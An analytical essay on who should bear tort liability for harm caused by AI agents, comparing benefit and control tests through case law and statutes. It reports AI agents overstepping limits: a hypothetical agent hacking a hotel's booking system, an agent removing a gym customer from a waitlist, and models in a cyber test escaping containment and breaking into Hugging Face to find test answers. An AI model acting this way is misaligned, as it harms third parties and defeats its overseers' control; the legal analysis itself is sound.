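# Should liability for harm done by AI agents fall on those who benefit or those who control?

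## The companies behind an AI agent and the ways they can be liable

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, making purchases or running code, with little or no human approval of each step. When an agent harms someone who never agreed to deal with it, that person usually seeks compensation through tort law, which lets people who suffer a wrong claim money from whoever is legally responsible for it. It is hard to say who is responsible for harm done by an agent, because several companies are usually behind a single agent and each can blame the others.

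The benefit test assigns liability to the party that profits from the activity that caused the harm, and the control test assigns it to the party that could direct the activity or prevent the harm. Both ideas are much older than computers, and for most accidents they lead to the same defendant. A haulage company, for example, profits from its lorries and also hires the drivers and services the brakes. With AI agents, the two tests can lead to different defendants, and the choice between them affects how much reason the companies that build the models have to spend money on safety.

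### Who does what in a working agent

A model provider, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trains the underlying AI model and sells access to it or releases it for others to run. A hosting operator, such as an agent platform or cloud service, operates the agent's software or the computers it runs on. The deployer is the business or person who puts the agent to work on a task.

The three parts work in a loop. The deployer types an instruction, and the operator's software passes it to the model with a list of available tools, such as a web browser, an email account and a payment card. The model outputs a request to use one of them, for example to open a page or submit a form. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the job is finished. The model only produces output, while the operator's software carries out every click and payment using access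 that the deployer granted.

Real arrangements are more complicated than a three-role model suggests. Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, counts four parties, treating the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user who gave it a task as separate. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, objects that most discussion assumes a simple chain from developer to deployer to user, which fits poorly when an agent does things that nobody considered when designing it. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar (2026) interviewed for *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, imagines an agent that splits its task among thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Three roles are still enough to show where the benefit test and the control test give different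 answers.

In a hypothetical case, a travel firm, the deployer, uses an agent that a hosting operator runs on a provider's model. A client wants rooms in a sold-out hotel, and an employee of the firm tells the agent to secure them. The agent finds a flaw in the hotel's booking system, breaks in, cancels other guests' reservations and takes the rooms. The hotel loses $2 million because it has to rehouse the guests and shut its system for repairs. Nobody at the three companies told the agent to break in.

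Something similar may already have happened on a small scale. In August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked his AI assistant to book gym classes. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the agent got round the gym's limit on advance bookings and reserved classes months ahead. When Andrew asked whether it could move him up a waitlist, it reportedly removed the customer in first place, which took Andrew from fourth to third, and then could not put that customer back. The gym's booking software apparently did not adequately check who was entitled to cancel a booking.

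Most of this rests on Andrew's own account, which many readers doubted because he works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the government's cyber security agency, issued advice that repeated the broadcaster's report without independently confirming it. If the story is true, Andrew was the deployer, and he seems to have been the operator too, running the agent software, OpenClaw, himself. He reportedly used Anthropic's Claude as the model, though OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, pointed out that nobody had specified which version.

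### The basic forms of liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) uses an AI example to set out the four things a claimant in California must prove: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach was both the actual and the legally relevant ("proximate") cause of the injury, and damage followed. The hotel might argue that the travel firm should have required an employee to approve bookings, that the operator should have blocked actions on other people's reservations, or that the provider should have tested whether its model would break into a system to complete a task.

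These arguments are not equally promising. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a body that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, published its view of negligence by AI companies. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce expects careless users to be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of narrow applications often to owe a duty of care. It expects the makers of general-purpose models to be less exposed when the harm comes from a downstream use that was unforeseeable or badly tested. On that view, the hotel's best claim is against the travel firm, the company that knows least about how the model works.

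Strict liability is liability for harm even where the defendant took reasonable care. The hotel would have to show that the agent caused the loss and that the rule covered the defendant, but the quality of anyone's testing would not matter. Discussing recent AI break-ins in ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, said by analogy that a tiger owner who puts no lock on the cage is responsible for what the animal does. This is a negligence argument, because the owner is at fault for leaving the cage unlocked. The common law has traditionally gone further and held tiger owners liable for an escape however good the lock was. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to extend strict liability to AI makers under current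 law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, such as an employer's liability for an employee's. If a human booking clerk at the travel firm had hacked the hotel in the course of the job, the firm would probably have to pay, however carefully it had trained the clerk. As the law stands, the firm is not vicariously liable when an AI agent does the same, because an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that an agent's behaviour can be a tort only if the agent had a legal duty to violate, and AI agents currently have no legal duties. But if a clerk was careless in using the agent, the firm is vicariously liable for the clerk.

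When several parties are liable for the same harm, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one of them. If a court found all three companies liable on that basis, the hotel could demand the full $2 million from whichever was richest or easiest to sue. Recourse is the paying party's right to recover some or all of the money from the others. If the provider paid the hotel, it could pursue the travel firm and the operator for their shares.

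### Paying the victim and bearing the cost

Who must pay the victim is a separate question from who bears the cost in the end. In a hypothetical case, a court holds all three companies jointly and severally liable and assigns half the responsibility to the provider, 30 per cent to the operator and 20 per cent to the travel firm. The hotel collects $2 million from the travel firm, which then recovers $1 million from the provider and $600,000 from the operator and bears the remaining $400,000.

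The losses would fall differently if the travel firm, when it signed up for the agent, had accepted terms capping its total recovery from the operator and the provider at $100,000. The hotel would still collect its $2 million, because it never signed those terms. But the travel firm would bear $1.9 million, and the provider would bear at most $100,000, even though the court assigned it half the responsibility.

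The UKJT expects contract to remain the main way AI companies and their customers divide risk. The law firm A&O Shearman describes application developers as a "squeezed middle" because they may try to disclaim liability to their customers, but are exposed if they cannot get matching protection from the model companies that supply them. Recourse can also fail if the party at fault has no money.

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), of the law firm Shoosmiths, cite an example from the taskforce's statement in which the two questions have different answers by design. An English hospital trust buys a diagnostic AI tool, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, because it owes the patient a duty it cannot hand over to a supplier. After paying the patient, it can seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute. The patient can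 easily identify whom to sue, and the company that made the mistake may still end up paying.

Arguments about AI liability often concern only one of the two questions. People who worry that victims will face a chain of companies blaming each other care about who pays first. Those who want model providers to test more carefully care about who bears the final cost, since a provider that can pass every bill to its customers has less to gain from preventing the harm. The benefit and control tests can also be used together. The travel firm could pay the hotel because it profits from the bookings, then recover the money from the provider because the provider could have trained the model to stop.

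### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

The hotel cannot sue the agent that broke into it, because a defendant has to be a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a company that can hold property and owe duties. The taskforce was firm that AI systems have no such status in English law, and that nobody, including an employer, can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI system as such. Even if a court could enter judgment against the agent, the agent owns nothing it could pay with.

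Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information, and he claimed the resulting loss before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. According to Mondaq, the tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02 for ordinary negligence. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that Moffatt had to show a duty of care, a careless and misleading statement, reasonable reliance on it and a loss.

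A defendant in a tort case can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an independent event broke the chain between its conduct and the harm. A company might argue that its AI agent's own unprompted choice was such an event. California barred this argument with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not assert that the AI autonomously caused the harm. No court had ruled on the defence when the legislature passed the bill.

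The statute removes one defense but creates no new claim. In the hotel's case, the provider could not argue that the model acted alone, but the hotel would still have to prove negligence or rely on another rule of liability. The provider could still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, including the hotel's for its flawed booking system. TechNet, an association of technology executives, had objected that the bill would in effect impose strict liability and remove arguments about foreseeability. The Senate's amendments largely answer that objection by expressly preserving those arguments.

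They also leave a difficulty, because a defendant cannot argue that the agent acted on its own but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. A competent lawyer will recast the first argument as the second. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill was meant to rule out the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably, but that is hard to reconcile with the text that passed. The problem may shrink with time. Calo, in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, observed that now that such incidents have begun to happen, it should not be so hard to prove that a company could have anticipated one.

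AB 316 also shows how easily the benefit and control tests blur. Its supporters argued that those who profit from AI must answer for it, but the statute applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the AI, and does not mention profit. A cloud company that only rented out computers might argue that it did none of these things, however much it earned.

### One company in every role, or three

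The incident Calo had in mind took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models got out of the test environment and onto the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set the task, so it was provider, operator and deployer at once. The test served its research, and it alone could have contained the models better, so the benefit test and the control test both point to OpenAI. According to Free Systems' *The Agents are Escaping*, identifying OpenAI took ten days, during which Hugging Face announced the breach and went to the FBI without knowing whose agents were responsible.

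People who agree on which company should be the defendant may still disagree about whether it must pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, noted that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken in, but that the law treats a break-in by an AI agent very differently. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah described a split between people who would hold the company strictly liable and people who would first ask whether it had been negligent. The bills that followed are divided in the same way. Hugging Face's chief executive said that Hugging Face would not sue for the time being, so no court has had to choose between the two standards.

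When three companies share the roles, even who the defendant should be is in dispute. The travel firm wanted the rooms and earns the commission on them, so the benefit test points most directly to it, though the operator and the provider collect fees too. But the travel firm cannot retrain the model, and it may have had no way of knowing that the model would attack a booking system. The provider could have trained the model to refuse, and the operator could have restricted what its software would carry out, so the control test points to them, at least for this kind of harm. Andrew's gym booking, if it happened as he described, is similar. He gained the place in the queue, but Steinberger remarked that the latest models from the leading companies would usually reject such behaviour, which suggests that the choice of model and its training mattered more than anything Andrew typed.

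## The case for making those who profit pay

The travel firm could not have retrained the model that broke into the hotel's booking system. On the benefit view, the firm should still pay for the damage, because it sent the agent out to earn money. Lawyers developed this idea in arguments about employers' vicarious liability.

### Why employers pay

Magnet (2024), in *Vicarious Liability and the Professional Employee*, traces the employer's liability to two sources. In ancient law it concerned the ownership and control of things, slaves and servants. In the industrial period it became a way to spread the losses that industry causes. Early courts rarely had to separate control from loss-spreading, since employers controlled the work of most employees in their cases. That became harder when firms began to employ professionals, whose work they controlled less closely, and an AI agent that picks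 its own steps raises a similar problem.

In *The Basis of Vicarious Liability* (1916), the English political theorist Harold Laski rejected nearly all the reasons judges and jurists had given for holding employers liable for their employees' wrongs. The maxim *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer") restates the rule without explaining it. The Victorian judge Willes said that someone able to pay ought to compensate the injured, which Laski thought had little to do with justice. The French jurist Pothier thought the rule made employers choose their staff carefully, but in most cases nobody alleged a careless choice. Lord Brougham came nearest to the benefit test when he wrote that an employee's acts are "done for my benefit, and under my direction". Laski replied that this describes an independent contractor's work just as well, and the law does not ordinarily make customers pay for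 a contractor's wrongs.

Laski's own answer was public policy. A business affects people who never chose to deal with it, so the state may attach conditions to running one, much as the law had long placed special liabilities on innkeepers, carriers and people who keep wild animals. He called the result "a social distribution of profit and loss". He also took from Jeremy Bentham the idea that an employer who has to pay will supervise the staff.

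William O. Douglas, a law professor who later sat on the US Supreme Court, treated liability as a business cost. In *Vicarious Liability and Administration of Risk I* (1929), he imagined a coal merchant whose driver carelessly injures someone while making a delivery. Under the popular "entrepreneur theory", the merchant pays and adds the cost to the price of coal, so coal buyers pay for the accidents that deliveries cause. Rival merchants face the same rule, and the efficient ones come out ahead.

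Douglas then listed four things the merchant can do about a risk: avoid it by not delivering, prevent accidents with better brakes and drivers, shift the risk to an insurer, or absorb the losses and distribute them through prices. He used the list to criticise the courts, which made the merchant pay when the driver went a block out of the way for tobacco but not when he went 25 miles past the customer's house on a private errand. The merchant could insure against the second accident as easily as the first, and could do about as much to prevent it. Douglas thought the real question was which costs a business should carry. He accepted that there had to be some limit, but had no data on where it lay.

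By 1961 "risk distribution" had become a slogan. That year Guido Calabresi, a young Yale professor, distinguished three meanings of the term: the effect of liability on how society uses scarce resources, the spreading of losses among many people, and the pursuit of a fair or otherwise desirable distribution (Geistfeld 2014, *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*). A rule can achieve one of these and fail at the others. A tax-funded scheme that compensated every accident victim would spread losses well, but the price of coal would not reflect how many pedestrians the coal lorries hit. In his later work Calabresi treated justice as a veto on ways of cutting accident costs, not as one more goal to trade off.

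Gregory Keating, of the University of Southern California, argued on grounds of fairness that those who gain from imposing a risk should bear the cost of the resulting accidents, even if they took reasonable care (*The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, 1997). Negligence law leaves the cost of a careful company's accidents with the victims, while the company, its owners and its customers keep the gains. That cost can ruin a victim, but an enterprise can spread it among everyone who gains from the activity, so that each share is small. Bharti and Kaur (2026), in *Enterprise Liability and Risk Governance in the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, summarise Keating's standard as a rule that, before anyone knows who will be hurt, is to everyone's advantage, including that of the person who turns out worst off.

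They also quote a different definition from the legal historian John Fabian Witt, under which firms should pay because they are best placed to avoid injuries and spread the cost. Witt's definition includes much of the control test. Keating's argument does not need that test, since a company that could not have prevented an accident has still kept the gains.

### Trying the arguments on the travel firm

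Fairness is a good reason to hold the firm liable. The firm chose the agent because it is cheaper or quicker than a clerk, and it collects the commission, while the hotel gained nothing and lost $2 million. The fair comparison is between that loss and the gains from the whole activity, since a firm that makes 50,000 bookings a year through the agent has gained from all of them, even if its commission on a few rooms is tiny beside the loss. Fairness is less useful for dividing liability. The operator and the provider earned fees from the same bookings, so they would owe something too, and working out how much means measuring what each party gained. The argument also weakens if the hotel uses agents of its own and imposes the same kind of risk on others.

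According to the argument about prices, liability affects what clients buy and which tools the firm uses. Suppose the agent saves the firm $6 per booking compared with a clerk, but break-ins cost hotels an average of $10 per booking the agent makes. If the hotels bear those losses, the firm uses the agent, and each booking leaves society $4 worse off. If the firm bears them, it goes back to clerks or waits for a safer agent. If the average harm were only $1, the firm would keep the agent and include that dollar in its prices.

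This would also work if the provider were liable, because it would raise its fees to cover break-ins and the travel firm would pay the higher fees. But if the provider charged everyone the same rate, people who use the model to draft letters would help pay for break-ins, and risky bookings would stay too cheap. Making deployers such as the travel firm liable puts the cost closer to the use that caused it. Either way, somebody has to estimate the $10, and for a technology this new the estimate would be little better than a guess.

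Loss spreading is the weakest reason to hold the travel firm liable. A $2 million judgment could bankrupt a firm with 30 employees. If the hotel belongs to a chain with cyber insurance, it may have spread the loss already. The provider could spread it furthest, since $2 million across 20 million paying customers is ten cents each. Douglas noted that a merchant's ability to shift a risk depends on access to insurance and has little to do with how much the merchant earned from the delivery. Loss spreading alone would put liability on whoever is large or well insured, which will sometimes be the victim.

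The last argument concerns accidents that happen however careful people are. Suppose the travel firm takes every precaution a court could reasonably expect, and one agent task in 200,000 still ends in a $2 million break-in. The expected harm is $10 a task. Under negligence the careful firm pays none of it, so it has no financial reason to avoid running ten times as many tasks. Under strict liability it would pay $10 a task on average and would drop tasks worth less than that, such as searching for rooms in sold-out hotels for clients who would be happy with the hotel next door. This is a good reason to make the travel firm in particular liable, because it decides how often to use the agent and for what. A supporter of the control test could accept this argument too, since deciding how much of a risky activity to do is a form of control.

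### Four court cases

Judges have been more willing to use the fairness argument than the economic ones. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard ship was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn when a sailor came back drunk from shore leave and, for no known reason, turned the wheels that opened the dock's valves. The tanks on one side flooded, the ship slid off its blocks, and both partly sank. Under the traditional test, an employer was liable only if the employee had acted at least partly to serve it, and the sailor plainly had not.

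Judge Henry Friendly, writing for the federal appeals court, held the government liable anyway. He wrote that a business cannot justly disclaim responsibility for "accidents which may fairly be said to be characteristic of its activities". Keeping a crew beside someone else's dock carries the risk that a sailor will damage it. If Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, the government would not have had to pay, because his service on the ship added nothing to that risk.

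Friendly did not think economics supported his result. He suggested that if the dock's owner bore the loss, its insurers might press it to put locks on the valves, which could prevent more accidents than making shipowners pay. The hotel with the flawed booking system is in a similar position. A court following Friendly could find that a break-in is a characteristic risk of sending an agent to booking sites, and hold the travel firm liable, even if it accepted that the hotel could have prevented the loss more cheaply.

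In *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held a non-profit foundation liable after an employee sexually abused a child in its care. The foundation ran homes for emotionally troubled children, where staff did what parents would do, including bathing the children and putting them to bed. It had not known that the employee was a paedophile. The court asked whether the employer's enterprise had materially increased the risk of the wrong, so that there was a strong connection between the work it assigned and the abuse. It considered the opportunity the job gave the employee, the intimacy and power that came with it, and the children's vulnerability.

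In *Bazley*, the foundation argued that non-profit bodies should be exempt from liability. The court agreed that it is fair for someone who employs others for economic gain to bear the losses of the enterprise, but it refused the exemption, reasoning that the foundation had still introduced the risk into the community. The court therefore treated profit as a reason for liability but did not require it.

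The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in the Christian Brothers case (2012). The Institute of the Brothers of the Christian Schools is a Catholic teaching order whose members taught at St William's, a residential school for boys in the north of England. About 170 men brought claims over alleged physical and sexual abuse there. The brothers' employment contracts were with the bodies that managed the school, and the order argued that it was not their employer.

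In the Christian Brothers case, Lord Phillips gave five reasons why making an employer pay is usually fair. The employer is more likely to have money or insurance, the employee was acting on its behalf, the work was probably part of its business, it created the risk by assigning the work, and it had some degree of control over the employee. The court asked whether the order's relationship with its members was close enough to employment, and whether that relationship was closely enough connected to the abuse. The order sent its members to teach, their teaching served its mission, and they handed their earnings over to it. The court held the order liable together with the school's managers, who had put the teachers to work. A model provider's position towards an agent is roughly like the order's, and a deployer's is roughly like the managers', though a provider does not choose its customers'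 tasks.

*Cox v. Ministry of Justice* (2016) is the most useful of the four for the benefit view. Susan Cox ran the kitchen at Swansea prison, where prisoners worked for £11.50 a week. One of them injured her by carelessly dropping a sack of rice on her. The prisoners had no employment contracts, but the UK Supreme Court held the ministry liable. Lord Reed gave little weight to the defendant's wealth or its control over the worker, and concentrated on the other three of Lord Phillips's reasons. Under Lord Reed's test, a defendant is liable if the wrongdoer's activities were an integral part of its business and for its benefit, and if it created the risk of the wrong by assigning those activities. The defendant need not seek a profit, and the prison benefited because the prisoners cooked its meals. Later decisions in the UK and Australia narrowed the doctrine.

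An AI agent that books hotel rooms for a travel firm fits Lord Reed's wording almost perfectly. The firm assigned the work, the work was part of its business, and the work carried the risk of a break-in. But the hotel cannot rely on *Cox*, because all four cases concerned a human who had committed a wrong, and an AI agent cannot yet commit a tort.

### Extending the idea to AI

David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor and former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, proposed strict liability for driverless car accidents that nobody can explain, where there is no human wrongdoer to blame. In his 2014 article *Machines Without Principals*, he suggested treating the companies that helped to build the car as a common enterprise, an idea from consumer protection law. The companies would be jointly liable, and the victim would not have to show which of them had caused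 the failure. *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems*, a 2022 article, applies the idea to medicine, where doctors and hospitals have distinct but overlapping duties.

Common enterprise liability suits a car better than an AI agent. The companies that supply a car's sensors, software and brakes work together on one product, and the carmaker chooses them all. A travel firm that uses an agent may have signed up for it online, and the agent's provider may never have heard of the firm. A court could find a common enterprise between the provider and an operator that builds on its model under a long-term contract, but it would have to stretch the meaning of "common" to include the travel firm.

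Anat Lior's 2020 article *AI Entities as AI Agents* compares an AI system to an employee and would hold the person or company behind it strictly liable, as an employer is. In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) maintains that AI has not displaced *respondeat superior* or tort law's other traditional doctrines. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) gives a practical reason for the comparison in *AI and Liability*. If a company must pay for the mistakes of human writers, lawyers or doctors but not for those of the AI that replaces them, the law subsidises the replacement.

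Two difficulties remain with treating the agent as an employee. A court would have to decide what counts as a wrong by an agent, perhaps by judging it against a careful human clerk. Without such a standard, the firm would owe money whenever its agent caused anyone a loss, even by booking the last room before a rival's agent did. It is also unclear who the employer is, because the travel firm gives the orders but the provider did the training. The comparison most naturally makes the deployer liable, and the provider only if the court is willing to find two employers, as in the Christian Brothers case.

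Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that courts can sort out who did what. They describe current agents as stochastic (partly random), dynamic (changing as a user works with them) and adaptive (able to change direction with the context). The person sets the goal, but the system chooses the means and sometimes redefines the smaller goals, so nobody can reliably attribute a given step to either one. In tort law, they would replace the inquiry into causes with strict or no-fault schemes at the enterprise or industry level.

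The term "responsibility gap", which Mukherjee and Chang credit to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias, describes the travel firm's position well. The firm profits from the agent's work, but no employee did anything wrong for which it could be vicariously liable. A no-fault scheme is more than the hotel needs, however. The logs of a booking agent would probably show which instruction a person typed and which requests the model then made, so the break-in may be easy to attribute. It is hard to establish whether anyone was at fault for it.

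### Logue's three conditions

Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, a paper of March 2026, sets a limit on how far the theory should go. He would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from AI systems such as driverless cars, medical AI and robots, regardless of fault. The case for this depends on three conditions:

1. The enterprise is the cheapest party to avoid the harm that will also respond to liability.
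2. Liability cannot usefully influence consumers. They misjudge the risks, and their health and disability insurers do not charge more for using a riskier AI product, so they have little financial reason to demand a safer one.
3. The risk left over after precautions is insurable, because injuries strike different people for unrelated reasons and the price of the product can cover them.

Financial advice fails the third condition. Suppose an AI adviser manages savings for 100,000 people and the stock market falls by a third. Nearly all of them lose money at once, including those who got excellent advice. Insurance works when the many people who suffer no loss in a given year can pay for the few who do, but here almost everyone would be claiming. Logue describes market risk as systematic, correlated and uninsurable, and strict liability for it would make the adviser guarantee prices it cannot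 influence. He accepts that the adviser may well be able to prevent careless advice at the lowest cost. For careless advice, he would rely on a heightened duty of care and fiduciary duties of loyalty. He would apply strict liability only to failures of execution, which would presumably include buying the wrong share.

The hotel's loss is financial, so it falls outside Logue's scheme, and applying his conditions to it gives a mixed result. Unlike a pedestrian, the hotel can be influenced by liability rules, because it can repair its own booking system. A single break-in is insurable. But if thousands of hotels use the same booking software and the agents attacking it run on the same model, one newly discovered flaw could lead to thousands of break-ins in a weekend. An insurer's losses would then resemble those from a market crash more than those from a year of car accidents.

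### Google's AI summaries

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publishing house brought up an AI Overview, the machine-written summary shown with search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for a scam to the company's name. According to the summary, the publisher was known for dubious practices and lured customers into subscription traps. The summary had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, which none of the linked pages connected to it. On 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG München I, 2026).

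The court attributed the summaries to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence it and its algorithms. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, also reads the ruling as one about control. Schneier quotes the court as calling the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", which sounds like the benefit test, but the court made that remark when weighing Google's right to free speech. An algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it, so the court regarded the service mainly as business and gave the speech less protection.

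Another part of the court's reasoning is closer to the benefit view. German courts had excused search engines from checking pages in advance because nobody could use the internet without them. The Munich court did not consider the summaries, which Google had chosen to add, necessary in the same way, and it declined to give them the same protection. The order covers future statements and awards no damages, and the publisher did not have to prove fault. Google intends to appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

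Google was provider, operator and deployer of its summaries, so the two tests had to give the same result. In a case from earlier the same month, Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, used a chatbot to promote its own services. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the chatbot wrongly described the company's two managing directors as medical specialists, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm attributed the answer to Aesthetify as its own conduct. The benefit test gives the same result for a deployer, though the case concerned unfair competition, not compensation for an injured outsider. Vetrugno notes that the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

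Schneier estimates the possible exposure by applying an error rate of about 10 per cent to 5 trillion searches a year, which gives some 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The estimate is too high, because not every search produces a summary and most errors hurt nobody. But it shows why the amount of an activity matters as well as the care taken. If Google cannot make the summaries reliable enough, it can still stop showing them for searches about whether a named business is a fraud.

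### Is it just expensive insurance?

George Priest of Yale Law School made the best-known economic attack on enterprise liability in the 1980s. He argued that when a manufacturer must pay for every injury, the price of the product includes an insurance premium that the buyer cannot refuse. He considered this insurance bad value because it covers pain and suffering, for which people rarely buy insurance themselves, and because lawyers take a large part of the money. Rich and poor buyers pay the same premium, although the rich collect more for lost earnings. Careful buyers subsidise careless ones and may stop buying the product. Priest blamed this for the American insurance crisis of the mid-1980s, when liability premiums rose steeply and some businesses could not get cover.

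Many scholars favour strict enterprise liability for AI because its decisions are opaque and negligence is hard to prove. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, replies that such liability leaves potential victims worse off if the extra safety is worth less to them than the increase in what they pay to insure against injury.

The hotel can easily reply to Priest that it never bought the agent. Buyers of a lawnmower pay for compulsory insurance in its price, but here the travel firm's clients, for whom the agent was working, would pay for the hotel's protection. This reply will weaken as agents spread, because a hotel that uses them will pay the higher prices too. Relying on the hotel's own insurance also has a drawback that Priest's comparison can hide. If that insurer pays and the matter ends there, the companies behind the agent have no more reason to prevent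 the next break-in than before. An insurer can often pay its customer and then sue whoever was responsible, which keeps the pressure on those companies but brings back the legal costs.

Logue accepts part of the complaint about cost. His scheme copies workers' compensation, replacing lawsuits with administrative decisions and fixed scales of benefits, and claimants would give up their state tort claims. He also uses the insurance argument to support his scheme, since a consumer's health insurer that ignores AI risks does nothing to discourage them.

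Priest's objection seriously weakens the argument from loss spreading, because victims who can insure themselves more cheaply do not need tort law to spread their losses. It does not answer Keating's argument, which is about who ought to pay rather than who can insure at the lowest price. Whether it defeats the arguments about prices and activity depends on how much safer liability makes the activity, and Geistfeld is right that this is what needs to be established.

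### Who else profits?

If profiting from the bookings were enough to create liability, the travel firm would be only one defendant among many. Its shareholders receive dividends, the client got the rooms, the cloud company was paid for the computing, and the firm's landlord collects rent that comes out of the commissions. Laski's criticism of Lord Brougham applies here, because a test that covers everyone who gains does not single out an employer or anyone else.

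Supporters of the benefit view can fairly reply that shareholders and customers already pay. A judgment against the firm reduces the value of its shares, and if the firm raises its fees, its clients bear part of the cost. By suing the firm, the hotel reaches all of them through one defendant, roughly in proportion to their stake, and nobody has to trace each person's gain. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a thinly funded firm may go bankrupt and leave most of the $2 million unpaid. Clients who took their rooms last month also will not pay next month's higher fees.

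The cloud company and the landlord need a different answer. Lord Reed's test in *Cox* provides one by requiring that the defendant assigned the activity as part of its own business as well as benefited from it. Arranging hotel rooms is the travel firm's business, not its landlord's. Keating's principle is similarly limited to people who gain from imposing a risk, and the landlord imposed none. But in both versions, the benefit explains why it is fair for the defendant to pay, while the decision to send the agent out determines who the defendant is. The landlord had no say in that decision, and the provider had none in this particular booking, though it did decide what kind of model to sell.

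## The case for making those in control pay

The provider had decided how to train the model, how long to test it and when to start selling it, all long before the travel firm's booking. Supporters of the control test think decisions of this kind should determine who pays for the hotel's $2 million loss. They argue from both incentives and fairness.

Liability changes behaviour only when it falls on someone who can act on it. If a court makes the travel firm pay for the whole harm, the firm can watch its agents more closely or stop using them, but it cannot retrain the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law to the chain of companies behind an agent. It concludes that the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost should be liable. Where several companies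 could each reduce it, any company the rule exempts will spend too little on safety.

A defender of the benefit test can answer that the firm will pass the pressure on to providers by switching to a safer model, but that works only for faults the firm notices. If one task in 200,000 ends in a break-in, a firm that makes 50,000 bookings a year will see one about every four years, far too rarely to compare two providers. A provider with thousands of such customers could spot the pattern in weeks.

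Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, made the fairness argument in *The Common Law* in 1881. He thought that making someone pay for harm a prudent person would not have foreseen is no more justifiable than making them insure a neighbour against lightning. The travel firm asked for hotel rooms and may have had no reason to expect a crime. Keating would reply that the firm gains from every booking, while nobody gains from lightning. They disagree about whether choosing to run a risk for profit is enough to make someone answerable for it, and facts about AI agents will not settle that.

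### Employees and independent contractors

Employers' liability for other people's wrongs has long depended on control. Section 7.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US agency law, defines an employee as an agent whose principal (the person the agent acts for) "controls or has the right to control the manner and means" of the work. The right is enough, even if the principal never uses it. A restaurant owner who stays out of the kitchen still employs the cook, because the owner could change how the cook prepares the food. A householder who hires a plumber to fix a tap has no say in how the plumber does it, so the plumber is normally an independent contractor, and the householder is not vicariously liable for the plumber's carelessness.

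A contract clause rarely settles the question, so courts look at signs such as who supplies the tools, how skilled the work is, and whether the principal pays by the hour or by the job. They also ask whether the work is part of the principal's regular business, which is closer to the benefit test.

An AI agent fits this test badly. The travel firm states a goal and lets the agent pick the steps, as it would with a plumber, but it can also interrupt the agent and tell it to proceed differently, as it could with a clerk. The Restatement's test also assumes that a single principal controls the "manner and means" of the work, but the provider's training also helped shape how the agent broke in.

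### Three cases that limited vicarious liability

*Cox*, the prison kitchen case, seemed to extend vicarious liability to almost anyone whose work served the defendant's business. The UK Supreme Court drew a limit four years later in *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020). Barclays had sent job applicants to Gordon Bates, a self-employed doctor, for medical examinations, and 126 people alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The lower courts held the bank liable, partly because it controlled the examinations by arranging the appointments and writing the questions on the form.

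The Supreme Court unanimously held that the rule against vicarious liability for independent contractors had survived *Cox* (Redmond and Cross, 2020, *Vicarious Liability for the Torts of an Independent Contractor*). Lady Hale pointed out that the bank also arranged work for its window cleaners and auditors. Dr Bates earned a fee for each report, could turn work down and had other patients, so he was in business on his own account. A contract cannot settle the point by itself, because the facts of a relationship can override what the parties agreed, as the law firm CMS notes in *Supreme Court finds employers less likely to be vicariously liable*.

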